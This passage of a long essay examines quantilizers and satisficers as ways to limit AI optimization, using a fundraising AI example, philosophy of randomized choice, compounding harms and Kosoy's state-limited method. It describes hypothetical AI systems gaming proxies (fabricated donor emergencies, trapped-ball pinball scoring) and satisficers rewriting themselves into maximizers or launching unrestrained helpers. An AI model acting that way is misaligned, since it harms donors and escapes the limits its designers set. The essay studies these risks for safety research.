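|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3-quantilizer | 8.34 | 3.66 | 4.68 |
| 0.3-quantilizer with a perfect filter | 8.32 | 0.33 | 7.99 |
| 0.3-quantilizer with a filter that misses 1% | 8.32 | 0.36 | 7.96 |
| Maximizer with a filter that misses 1% | 12 | 1000 | −988 |

The filter loses almost no funds and removes most of the harm. But it works only because the quantilizer doesn't search for gaps in the filter. A maximizer goes through all the fabricated emergencies, finds one that the filter misses, and uses it every time.

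The quantilizer's bound on expected harm also covers harms that no filter would catch. Courts don't hold people responsible for kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen, so an action can pass the legal test and still turn out badly. However, a filter that removes half of the human's behavior doubles the probability of everything that remains, and so doubles the bound on any harm it missed.

Lawyers distinguish specific rules, such as a ban on lying to donors, from standards, such as reasonable care, which apply even to cases that nobody has listed. Someone has to interpret a standard, and a jury does so only after the harm is done. The AI would need a judgment on each plan in advance, probably from a model that predicts what people would find reasonable. That model would also be a learned imitator, least reliable in the unprecedented cases that Cohen and colleagues worry about. It may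 also have learned the wrong community's standards. Rane imagines a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks, which can't tell poachers from farmers protecting their livestock.

Designers also need to know how often the filter fails, but Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants independent experts or government bodies to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

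When the model is unsure, the AI could ask the director. *Acting with AI* (2026) would make this part of the legal standard. Its test of reasonable care covers how the developer built the agent, including whether the agent asks for confirmation before committing the user to something and keeps logs that show where it departed from its instructions. A director who knowingly switched off these checks might bear more of the blame for a fabricated emergency.

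## Choosing among good-enough options, and whether chance may decide

When a rule makes several acts acceptable, the agent still has to choose one. Omar, the fundraiser who may send any letter worth at least 5, has five such letters and can send whichever he likes. An AI needs a rule for making this choice. If its designers don't write one, it will follow an accidental one, such as taking the first option its program lists.

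### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". We choose when a preference for one option settles what we do, and we pick when we are indifferent but take one anyway, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people often pick, and that government officials sometimes do well to pick too, because it is easier than choosing.

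Omar isn't picking in this sense, since he knows that the letter worth 10 is better than the one worth 5, even though his standard permits both. He needs no reason to prefer the letter he sends if the two are equally good in every way. Otherwise Pettit's question still applies, because Omar is treating unequal options as though they were tied.

A quantilizer does the same thing inside its top group. It scores the phone campaign above the well-researched appeal but doesn't favor the phone campaign when it draws an action at random. The designers have an answer for Pettit, because their doubt about the score is a reason to draw at random. But neither they nor the AI has a reason for the particular action drawn.

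Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. He also distinguishes picking from similar acts, including acting on a hunch and tossing a coin. An agent whose reasons have run out therefore has at least four options. It can simply pick, draw lots, defer to someone else, or go by a judgment it cannot explain, like an editor who finds one of two good letters warmer.

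When people choose, picking is easy to confuse with drawing lots, and the difference matters more in a machine. A shopper who thinks she picks at random may always take the can on the left, whereas in a lottery somebody fixes the odds beforehand. A program has to follow some procedure, so an AI that seems to pick is either following a hidden order or drawing lots at odds that somebody ought to know.

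### Five ways to settle it

Suppose the fundraising AI may take any kind of action with a funds score of at least 7, which leaves the well-researched appeal, the phone campaign and the fabricated emergency. The table compares five ways of choosing one.

| How the AI settles | What it does | Most it multiplies an action's frequency | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable action it draws from the human's habits | Usually the well-researched appeal, sometimes the phone campaign, rarely the emergency | 3.3 times | 4.68 |
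| Takes the most usual acceptable action | Always the well-researched appeal | 5 times | 8 |
| Takes the one with the smallest side effects, measured by people contacted | The emergency, if one post on the charity's website is enough to run it | 1000 times | −988 |
| Asks the director | Whatever she approves | No fixed limit | Depends on her |
| Draws lots with equal odds | Each a third of the time | 333 times | −324 |

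The most usual action does best, but the designers can't see the last column. The well-researched appeal happens to be harmless in this example, but the rule didn't ensure that.

A measure of side effects is another proxy, and a bad one leads to the emergency. For this reason, aspiration-based agents, which aim for a target range, use several safety criteria and leave only the last step partly to chance. Asking the director works when she knows something the AI doesn't. If the AI shows her only the funds scores, she can't choose any better than it can. And if the acceptable options hardly differ, asking wastes her time.

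Of the rules that involve chance, giving each option equal odds is the worst because it ignores the human's habits, even though it looks impartial. Anyone who defends leaving the choice to chance therefore has to defend particular odds.

### The argument that a coin never helps

The standard view in decision theory, often called Bayesian, is that an agent should assign a probability to each possible state of the world and maximize expected value. Such an agent never needs to choose by tossing a coin. If a fundraiser values the ordinary appeal at 5 and the well-researched one at 8, tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. A biased coin gives some other value between 5 and 8. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so some single act is always at least as good as the coin toss.

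Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives the general condition. Let V be the value an agent assigns to each way of acting, including random ones, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be any two of these. If

V(r × δ₁ + (1 − r) × δ₂) ≤ r × V(δ₁) + (1 − r) × V(δ₂)

for every probability r, then V is convex and randomizing is never strictly better than the best single act. Expected value meets this condition, with both sides always equal. Anyone who thinks a coin is strictly better must therefore assess actions in some other way, or reject one of the assumptions behind the argument.

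A coin doesn't even help to break a tie. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that if a traveler torn between two equally good flights lets herself use a coin, she then has infinitely many equally good options, one for each possible bias of the coin. He also notes that it is strange to want the coin, since she would be deliberately giving up the chance to know for certain what she was going to do.

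### When randomizing makes sense

Icard accepts the argument within its limits, but finds two good reasons to randomize anyway. One is that an agent may run out of time to think when the best option it has found is a random one. A football player about to take a penalty can't work out which way a shrewd goalkeeper will dive. Choosing a side by tossing a fair coin gives him at least an even chance of kicking the other way. He might find a better plan with an hour of study, but he has to kick now.

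The other reason is limited memory, and it applies even to an agent for whom thinking takes no effort. Icard imagines a driver who will meet 35 stop signs. At each sign she skips, there is a 10% chance of a ticket that costs 20. Each stop wears out her car a little more than the last, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total. Her best plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip any 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. But if she can't remember what she did at earlier signs, she can't carry out that plan. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 71. Skipping each sign with a probability of 10% costs about 27.4 on average, which is better than either and nearly as good as the best plan.

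Icard's other example is an agent that watches tosses of a coin and must guess whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The agent can remember only its current guess. If it follows fixed rules, the best it can do is guess 99% until it sees tails, then guess 90% forever. After 200 tosses it is right only 57% of the time. If it instead switches back to 99% at random, on about 3% of the heads it sees, it is right about 77% of the time, however long it watches.

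Some AI systems are in the driver's position. Suppose a charity's AI answers each donor in a separate session that has no record of the others, and the charity wants to phone about one donor in ten. A fixed rule that ignores the donor's details can't achieve this, because every session would make the same choice. Each session can instead select its donor for a call with a one in ten chance.

People also randomize so that others can't predict them. In one puzzle, Death will meet you in Aleppo or Damascus, whichever city an oracle predicts you will go to. If the oracle can foresee that you will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing it raises your chance of survival from zero to a half. Zollman argues that the coin helps only by making you unpredictable, since going to Aleppo for certain without the oracle's knowing would be just as good. Poker players also need to be unpredictable when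 they bluff, but Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that, in a simplified game, a player can bluff by a fixed rule based on his hidden card. Because his opponent can't see the card, she can't tell whether he is following a rule or tossing a coin.

### Why a draw protects against the worst case

The designers of the fundraising AI can't put a probability on each possible hidden harm. Zollman shows that this kind of uncertainty can make tossing a coin strictly better for a cautious agent, even when nobody is trying to guess the choice. In his example, a traveler can book a short connection or a long one and knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%.

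Suppose the short connection is worth 1 if there is no delay and 0 if she misses her next flight. The long one is worth 0.8 if there is a delay and 0.3 if there isn't. She judges each option by its lowest expected value over the range. That is 0.3 for the short connection, when a delay is most likely, and 0.4 for the long one, when a delay is least likely. If she lets a fair coin decide, it is 0.475. The coin does better because the probability of delay that is worst for one booking is best for the other. The lowest expected value of a mixture can therefore exceed the weighted average of its options' lowest expected values, which violates the convexity that the Bayesian argument needs.

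A quantilizer works in the same way. Suppose again that the human's habits do at most 1.1 units of harm on average, and the designers don't know which actions do it. An AI that always sends the well-researched appeal risks all the harm coming from those appeals. The human sends one in 20% of her campaigns, so each could do as much as 1.1/0.2 = 5.5 units of harm. In general, an act with base probability p can do at most 1/p times the human's average harm. Always sending the well-researched appeal therefore does at most 5 times that average, the same bound as for a 0.2-quantilizer.

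| Way of acting | Expected funds | Bound on harm | Worst possible harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the well-researched appeal | 8 | 5 times | 5.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 8.52 | 5 times | 5.50 | 3.02 |
| Always the ordinary appeal | 5 | 2.5 times | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.4-quantilizer | 7.51 | 2.5 times | 2.75 | 4.76 |
| 0.7-quantilizer | 6.43 | 1.43 times | 1.57 | 4.86 |

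The quantilizer raises more than the fixed act with the same bound. It can also have a lower bound than any fixed act, because the human takes even her most common action only 40% of the time. The 0.7-quantilizer guarantees 4.86, compared with at most 2.50 for any single act.

The 0.7-quantilizer is safer because its average harm is the same whichever option the harm comes from. If all the harm comes from well-researched appeals, each one causes 5.5 units of harm, but the AI sends one only 28.6% of the time, so the average is 1.57. If it all comes from ordinary appeals, each one causes 2.75 units and the AI sends one 57.1% of the time, so the average is again 1.57. It is also 1.57 if all the harm comes from the phone campaign or all from the fabricated emergency.

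The fixed act in this table is a type of letter, not a single wording. An AI that always sent the same letter would have a far weaker bound, but one that drew a new wording each time from the human's well-researched appeals would keep the bound of 5.

A Bayesian can reply that the designers should estimate where the harm is. Suppose they think it all comes from one of the five kinds of action, and that each is equally likely. The expected result of always sending the well-researched appeal is 8 − 0.2 × 5.5 = 6.9, against about 5.2 for the 0.7-quantilizer. If they believe their estimate, they should always send the appeal. If the estimate is wrong and the appeals cause the harm, that policy brings only 2.5, while the quantilizer still brings 4.86. So the case for drawing at random depends on how much the designers trust their own probabilities for harms they may not have thought of.

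### Living with the result

A cautious agent that prefers to toss a coin may dislike the option the coin selects. Suppose a friend tosses the coin for Zollman's traveler and books the short connection. The traveler's lowest expected value falls from 0.475 to 0.3. She would like to toss again, and she wishes she had booked the long connection. Zollman thinks that any theory on which an agent strictly prefers a mixture has to deal with this problem.

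The fundraising AI has the same problem. Once it draws the phone campaign, its guaranteed result is 9 − 11.1 = −2.1, because the campaign could do up to 11.1 units of harm if it were the source of all the harm. If the AI redrew until it got the action with the best guarantee, it would always send the well-researched appeal, and its guarantee before drawing would fall from 4.86 to 2.50. To keep the higher guarantee, it has to accept whatever it draws.

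The AI should still be able to refuse some results of the draw. Drawing a phone campaign gives it no new information about phone campaigns, so the draw is no reason to think worse of them. But if the AI reads the letter it has drawn and finds a lie, it has learned something about the letter. So it can reject an action because of what it knows about the action, but not merely because the worst case looks worse after the draw.

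Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that people can reduce the regret they may feel after a decision by leaving it to a coin. According to Shao, this makes a coin toss the only rational method in some evenly balanced dilemmas, and a rational one in some that aren't balanced. The charity's director might reasonably toss a coin between two equally good causes to avoid tormenting herself over the choice. But her peace of mind would be a poor reason for letting chance pick an action that cheats a donor. An AI that feels no regret would not get this benefit at all.

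### Lotteries among people with equal claims

Chance is easier to defend morally when several people deserve something and there isn't enough for all of them. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) starts from a theory that the philosopher John Broome published in 1990. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good when fairness, and not just the benefit to her, is a reason for her to get it. Two patients with equal need who have waited equally long have equal claims to a kidney. If a hospital gives it to one of them without a lottery, it overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as a substitute for the good itself.

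Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves none. He proposes lotteries that give stronger claims better odds. If there is one kidney and two patients whose chances of surviving are 51% and 49%, each would have a nearly even chance of getting it. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to this when claims are far apart. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, he thinks it would be very unfair for the second to win the draw.

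Jain and colleagues answer Hooker with a partial lottery. People with the strongest claims are selected outright, those with the weakest are rejected, and the draw covers only people near the cutoff. To test how much this reduces accuracy, they used Swiss records from 2003 to predict who would stay unemployed for at least a year, and imagined a program with places for a quarter of the people. When the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of them became long-term unemployed. Filling half the places by a weighted lottery among the people nearest the cutoff lowered this figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

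They also tried a lottery that depended on how uncertain each prediction was. They trained the same kind of model eleven times on random samples of the data. Anyone ranked in the top quarter by all eleven models got a place. Anyone ranked there by only some of them entered a draw, with better odds the more models had done so. With one type of model, this filled 32% of the places by lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 when the same number of places near the cutoff were randomized. The loss is small because the ranking is unreliable for the people in the draw.

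This resembles the reasoning behind quantilizers, which also disregard differences in score that the designers don't trust. But Jain and colleagues weight people by the strength of their claims, while a quantilizer weights options by how often the human chooses them. Suppose the charity has one heating grant for three families with equal claims, and the human gives such grants 80% of the time to the family she knows. If all three score the same, a quantilizer will also choose that family 80% of the time, whatever the value of q. These odds are meant to limit harm, but they can be plainly unfair.

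Fairness can also be a reason to randomize when many decision-makers choose from the same pool. Suppose four employers each interview 25 of the same 100 equally good applicants. If all four use the same ranking software, 75 people get no interview anywhere. If each employer draws lots instead, about 32 people get none (0.75⁴ = 0.316). Jain and colleagues note that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies get hiring tools from the same vendor. In their simulations with normally distributed claims, giving up about 2 points of expected benefit reduced rejection by every decision-maker by more than a fifth when there were more than two of them.

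They don't think lotteries are always fair. Randomizing verdicts in a criminal court would be unfair, because the court has to find out whether the accusation against each defendant is true, not ration a limited supply of acquittals. A kidney lottery is fair because somebody has to go without. In the case of the fundraising AI, no donor has to be cheated, so a lottery that decides which donors are cheated would not be fair.

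### An emergency once in 500 decisions

A 0.5-quantilizer fabricates an emergency in 0.2% of its decisions. Whether this is defensible depends on what the designers know.

Suppose the designers know only that the human's average harm is at most 1.1, not whether any of her actions is seriously harmful. Compared with copying her, the AI raises 1.9 more in funds on average and does 1.1 more harm, a net gain of 0.8. But the charity's beneficiaries get the funds and the donors suffer the harm, so the net gain alone doesn't justify the policy. The designers have to defend it as people defend other risks they impose on others. They can say that the purpose is worthwhile, the risk is low, and they had no easy way to lower it further.

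That last claim would be false in this case. If the designers drew 3000 actions from the human's habits, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one fabricated emergency. It would rank first because it has the highest score, so they could find it by reading a few entries. Real harms may be harder to recognize, but designers who never look at the top of their list can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't know what was there.

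If they do know, they can remove the fabricated emergency before quantilizing, as the legal filter would. Keeping it in the draw would expose donors to 2 extra units of expected harm to gain about 0.01 in funds.

The objection to keeping it doesn't depend on these numbers. A fundraiser might put 499 honest letters and one fraudulent letter into a hat and send whichever she draws. If she draws the fraudulent one, the low odds don't make it acceptable to send, because she can read it and is free to put it back. Giving an act a small chance of being selected doesn't change what the act is, so chance can properly decide only among acts that would each be permissible if the agent did them on purpose. The same goes for a satisficer on Mulgan's bridge who tosses a coin between pushing the sandbag and shooting Bob.

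Someone might object that we do tolerate small chances of terrible results. A careful driver knows she might kill a pedestrian. But she doesn't decide to kill anyone, and she would brake if she saw the pedestrian. The fundraiser with the hat sees what she is about to do and goes ahead. An AI that writes a fake appeal because the draw selected it is more like the fundraiser, at least if it can recognize the appeal as fake.

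Removing known wrongs first settles most of the moral case, but a draw could still produce a wrong act that the designers failed to recognize. Banning every draw that could possibly produce a wrong act would rule out hiring people, and it would rule out most AI systems, since a language model gives some probability to almost any text. The defensible rule seems to be that designers must remove the acts they know to be wrong and keep the chance of unrecognized wrong acts low.

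Some acts fall between the two. The designers may think it 30% likely that a certain kind of letter misleads older donors. They could remove the letter, lower its score to reflect the risk, or ask someone who knows older donors. Drawing lots doesn't help until they have decided whether the letter belongs in the draw.

### Explanation, repeatability and blame

A donor may ask why a charity's AI sent her a particular letter. If the AI picked it at random, the designers can explain why the letter was in the draw and what its odds were, but not why it was chosen over the others. That doesn't matter if the letters were all good. A family that didn't get a heating grant may want a better explanation. Telling them they had the same chance as the other applicants is a good answer if all the claims were equal, but not if theirs was stronger and the AI never checked.

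If the AI chooses at random, an auditor who gives it the same inputs may get a different letter. But computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so an AI that records the seed, the candidates, their scores and the cutoff can reproduce any past draw exactly. If outsiders could guess the seed in advance, they could again predict the draw and time an application to suit it. The AI can keep the seed secret until the draw is over and then disclose it.

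Records also protect against a less obvious abuse. Zollman describes a scientist who tries several apparently objective ways of assigning patients to treatments and keeps the one most likely to favor the result she wants. A charity's manager could do the same with a quantilizer by running it repeatedly and using the action with the highest score. If he runs a 0.5-quantilizer 100 times, the chance that a fabricated emergency comes up and is chosen is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. His selection breaks the limit even though each draw obeys it. An audit would catch this only if the log included the draws he discarded.

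A fixed rule is repeatable, but it can be just as arbitrary as chance. Jain and colleagues note that equally accurate models may disagree about the same person, and that adding or removing one other person's record can radically change a prediction. A deterministic system would then reject that person every time because of an accident of its training data. Human inconsistency is also a poor source of chance. Judges disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions, but this variation doesn't follow the strength of people's claims, and bias can concentrate the bad results on the same groups.

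People seem to blame others less for what a coin decides. Zollman cites a 2013 experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which people were more forgiving of apparently unfair behavior that followed a coin toss, even when the person who benefited could have been fair without the coin. This is a reason for suspicion when a company says its AI chose at random, because the company decided which actions could come up and how likely each one was.

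Suppose two charities install the same 0.5-quantilizer with the same care, and in the first year, by chance, only one sends out an appeal about a fabricated emergency. That charity owes its donors their money back. But if the designers' decision was careless, it was equally careless at both charities, and the other charity has just as much reason to remove that appeal from the options the quantilizer can select.

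## Repeated decisions, delegation and self-modification

A quantilizer limits the expected harm of one decision to 1/q times that of its base distribution, but an AI that raises money for a charity will make thousands of decisions. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, because the 1/q factors for single decisions can multiply. An AI could also lose its restraint in one step by handing the work to a stronger optimizer or turning itself into one.

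### Two choices instead of one

Taylor's example has two unconnected games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution makes every number equally likely. If an AI with a q of 12.5% quantilizes each game separately, it draws both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. If it instead treats the two numbers as a single choice, it draws from the best 12.5% of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5, so it might name 0.6 and 0.95.

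Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. A player who named numbers at random would cause it 1/64 of the time (1/8 × 1/8). The AI that quantilizes each game separately always causes it, so its expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. The AI that quantilizes pairs causes it one time in eight, which is 8 times as often as the random player. Its total score averages about 1.67, compared with 1.88 for the AI that quantilizes each game separately and 1 for random play.

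If each of n decisions can make an option up to 1/q times as likely, a sequence of n options can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.5 and ten decisions, the limit is 2¹⁰ = 1024 times.

Suppose a careful fundraiser sends her donors ten letters each season. Half of her letters, chosen at random, are pressing ones that raise more money. Donors can cope with a few of these, but ten in a row lead some of them to give away their rent money. She sends ten pressing letters in one season out of 1024, on average. A 0.5-quantilizer that chooses each letter separately sends ten every season, although no single letter is unusual. The table compares this with copying her and with two ways of keeping the limit at 2 for the whole season.

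| Rule | Pressing letters per season | Chance that all ten are pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the human | 5 | 1 in 1024 |
| Quantilize each letter with a q of 0.933 | 5.4 | 1 in 512 |
| Quantilize the whole season with a q of 0.5 | 6.2 | 1 in 512 |
| Quantilize each letter with a q of 0.5 | 10 | Certain |

Quantilizing the season as a whole raises more than quantilizing each letter very gently, with the same guarantee. But the AI's advantage over the human shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If the AI treated a thousand letters as one choice, it would send about 513 pressing letters where she would send 500. A related worry, discussed on Arbital, is that a quantilizer will fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable to begin with.

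### Harms that add up

The factor of 1024 is a worst case that requires the harm to come from a combination of letters. If each letter did its own harm regardless of the others, the total would be the sum of ten separate harms. Each letter's expected harm would be at most 1/q times that of a letter written by the human, so the expected total would also be at most 1/q times the human's, however many decisions there were.

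The factor stays the same over repeated decisions, but the total harm grows. Over a thousand campaigns, the careful human in the charity example fabricates one emergency on average and a 0.5-quantilizer fabricates two. The chance of at least one fabrication is about 63% for the human and 86% for the quantilizer.

Taylor thinks it can be dangerous to assume that harms add up, and gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base distribution makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI's trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile AI, anyone who assumes additive harm will still conclude that the trading AI is at most twice as harmful as random trading, because the base distribution would make each of its choices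 half the time. But random trading would produce that file with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000.

Taylor points out that an agent that quantilizes each decision independently wouldn't write this program. The example is an objection to the assumption, which would approve an agent that did write it. Taylor's intuition is that quantilizing each decision separately is usually safe. The open problem is to find a limit that allows this while ruling out the hostile trader. Such a limit would have to be stricter than the additive one but looser than a limit on every possible combination.

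### Limiting the time spent in each state

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, extended quantilizing to decisions that affect one another. She uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and its action in each state determines the odds of the next. Each state has a reward the designers know, such as the funds raised that week, and may also have a penalty they don't know. A reference policy, which is a rule for how to act in each state, serves as the base distribution. It could describe what a careful human would do.

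Kosoy's method limits how much time the agent spends in each state, compared with the reference policy. If the agent spends 6% of its time in a state where the human would spend 2%, the ratio for that state is 3. Let m be the largest such ratio over all the states. The agent's average penalty can't exceed m times the human's, whichever states have the penalties. So if k is the largest average penalty under the human's policy that the designers can't rule out, the agent guarantees at least

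average reward − k × m

and it follows the policy that makes this as large as possible. For a single decision, this is the quantilizer's guarantee with m in place of 1/q.

Suppose a regulator suspends any charity that runs phone campaigns three weeks in a row. The human runs one in 10% of weeks, chosen at random, so in any given three weeks her charity has a 1 in 1000 chance of being suspended. An AI that runs one in 20% of weeks obeys a limit of 2 on each choice, but raises the chance of suspension to 8 in 1000. Kosoy's method counts the run of consecutive phone weeks as part of the state. An agent with an m of 2 could start a run twice as often as the human, as long as it was no more likely than she is to continue one. The risk of suspension would only double.

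Kosoy also proved that a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Ranking whole policies directly would take far too long. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* points out that their number grows exponentially with the number of states, so any method that scans a large part of them soon becomes impractical. Even 20 states with 5 actions each allow about 95 trillion fixed policies. If q isn't too small, the AI can instead draw a few hundred complete plans from the human's habits and choose among the best of them, as it could with a season of letters.

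Kosoy's model attaches penalties to states, so they add up over time, and a harmful pattern counts only if the state records it. To cover the hostile trader, the state would have to include every trade so far, and by the end there would be more states than any computer could list. Designers who leave out relevant history run the risk Taylor described. Designers also have to know the odds of moving from one state to another. Kosoy left for later work the case where the agent has to learn these odds.

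### Handing the work to a maximizer

Limiting an AI's choices does little good if it can hand them to a system without those limits. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily meet its standard by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer with the same objective should do at least as well with any plan that would meet the satisficer's target. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is the satisficer's easiest option.

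A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and so expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximizer before the show.

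Another reader replied that Sally could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it without rewriting herself. That is true, but it would have to be the maximizer's strategy, because her target is the most that any strategy can achieve. The charity was in the same position in the lean month, when only a fabricated emergency could reach its threshold. With a target of 8.5, Sally could have stayed as she was.

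When the target is easy, "want" is too strong a word, because a satisficer that already expects to succeed has no reason to change itself. One commenter suggested that it might avoid grand plans because they provoke opposition. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer would by itself meet the standard, whereas a satisficer content to remain one forever might never get anything done. His argument shows that the satisficer's rule permits the change, which is worrying enough, but whether the change happens depends on how the AI searches for plans and breaks ties.

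Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of thinking and would accept building another satisficer, but it may find building a maximizer equally acceptable. The problem can arise even if the satisficer doesn't rewrite itself. Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought the real danger was a satisficer that builds a helper to gather resources, gets what it needs, and leaves the helper running.

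It is hard to say exactly which plans a ban on building other optimizers would cover. Even an ordinary thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target, and many devices fall between a thermostat and a second AI. According to Arbital, building a hard optimizer shouldn't count as a mild solution even if it takes the first AI very little effort. The same should apply to optimizing processes that a plan sets off as a side effect. Building another AI that is equally mild might be acceptable.

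### What a quantilizer's baseline has to exclude

Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer has a limit on how likely it is to build a maximizer. MIRI explains that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if this would be bizarre under its base distribution, even if the maximizer would score higher. Suppose the base distribution is the behavior of a careful human who would start an unrestrained optimizer in one campaign out of 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer will then do so in at most one campaign out of 10,000, even if this is the highest-scoring action.

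The protection is only as good as the base distribution, which will include delegation because people often delegate. If the human hands 2% of her campaigns to an agency that will do anything for money, and these campaigns raise the most, a 0.1-quantilizer will use the agency 20% of the time and a 0.02-quantilizer will use it every time. A human's habits are also a poor guide to self-modification, since she can't rewrite herself, though she might build a successor. If she would build restrained and unrestrained successors equally often, and the unrestrained ones raise more, a 0.5-quantilizer will always build an unrestrained one.

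Repetition makes this risk worse, because an AI that hands over its work even once may not get it back. If a quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting the unrestrained optimizer in each campaign, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over a thousand campaigns and 63% over ten thousand.

A chain of successors can drift even if each one is restrained. If a 0.5-quantilizer of human behavior builds another 0.5-quantilizer that uses its predecessor's behavior as a baseline, the successor draws from the top half of the top half. After ten generations, the AI draws from the top 1/1024 of what the human would do. If each successor instead used the human's own behavior as its baseline, no action would ever be more than twice as likely as it is for the human.

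An AI's reason for quantilizing also affects whether it would remain a quantilizer. If it quantilizes to get the best guaranteed result, it has a reason not to become a maximizer, because a maximizer would stake everything on one option, and that option could be the source of all the harm. If it only ranks options by funds and draws from the top, it has no such reason, and its restraint depends entirely on how rarely the people it learned from would have given up theirs.

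### Permissions summed over a life

The losses from moral permissions to do less also accumulate. Suppose Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative lets Nadia give her own losses five times the weight of other people's. Every month she could do a neighbor a favor worth 4 to the neighbor at a loss of 1 to herself. She may refuse, because 4 is less than 5 × 1. If she refuses every month for forty years, her neighbors miss out on 1920 and she saves 480. Her refusals are also permissible when the forty years are judged as a whole, because 1920 is less than 5 × 480. As with additive harm, the ratio of her neighbors' loss to her saving stays within its limit while their total loss keeps growing.

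Other permissions are harder to accept when someone uses them repeatedly. Rogers requires people to make an improvement only if it is appreciable, so Nadia may skip a kindness worth 0.01 if it would be a little trouble. If she skips one every day for thirty years, other people lose about 110 in total, more than twenty times what an ordinary appeal achieves, even though no single omission was appreciable.

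Judging one case at a time can also require too much of someone. Suppose that giving up an evening harms Nadia by 1 unit and does 8 units of good for others. She has to give it up, since the good is more than 5 times the harm to her. If she considers each evening without counting the ones she has already given up, she will end up with no evenings and no friends. Losing 300 evenings might harm her by 600 units rather than 300, because her friendships wouldn't survive it. The good done would be 2400 units, which is less than 5 × 600, so she may refuse to give them all up. She would still have to give up some, since losing ten evenings would harm her by about 10 units and do 80 units of good.

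This is a reason to judge longer stretches of a life. Philosophers who follow Kant call helping others an imperfect duty, which leaves people free to choose when and how to help but not to refuse altogether. But years of generosity wouldn't excuse Nadia for walking past a drowning child, so she needs a standard for each case as well as for the total. A quantilizer that treats a season as one choice doesn't need a second standard, because its limit covers every event within the season. A fabricated emergency in the third week is still at most twice as likely as it would be with the human.

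Even over many decisions, Nadia's neighbors can lose at most the good she could have done them, and the remedy is for her to do more. By contrast, the harm from an AI's combined choices can grow exponentially with the number of choices, and the remedy is usually to select less strongly at each step.

Delegation is less troubling in the moral case. Nadia can do her duty to the charity by hiring Ivan, who researches every appeal thoroughly, and nobody will object that he does more than she had to do herself. She could also decide to become like Ivan, since she may give up Scheffler's permission whenever she likes. That makes the permission no more stable than a satisficer's standard, but this is harmless as long as she and Ivan have the right aims. If Ivan cared only about the money and cheated donors, Nadia couldn't excuse herself by saying that she had merely hired him.

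If Ivan is cheap enough, Nadia even has to hire him, just as she had to send the better appeal once a volunteer did the research. But the designers of a fundraising AI have more reason for caution when a powerful helper is easy to start. The easier it is to start a stronger optimizer, the more often people will do it, and the more often it will appear in the behavior a quantilizer samples from.

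## Tests of limited optimization on AI systems

To test whether limiting optimization helps, researchers need two scores. The first is the proxy that the system optimizes, often a reward model trained to predict what people will prefer. The second, usually called the true reward, is a better measure that the system never sees and that researchers use to judge the results, such as whether a maths answer is correct, how well a simulated robot really performs or the score from a stronger reward model. In the charity example, the true reward would be the last column of the table, which the designers didn't have.

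### Quantilizing recorded games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and loses a point for every moment it takes to reach the finish. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so lingering on the right-hand hill scored better than finishing. In Hopper, a simulated robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the hidden harm was trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever.

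Carey used recordings of people playing 901 games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. He ranked the games by the proxy, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the players in those games. This treats a whole game as one choice, as the fundraising AI did with a season of letters. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy by trial and error.

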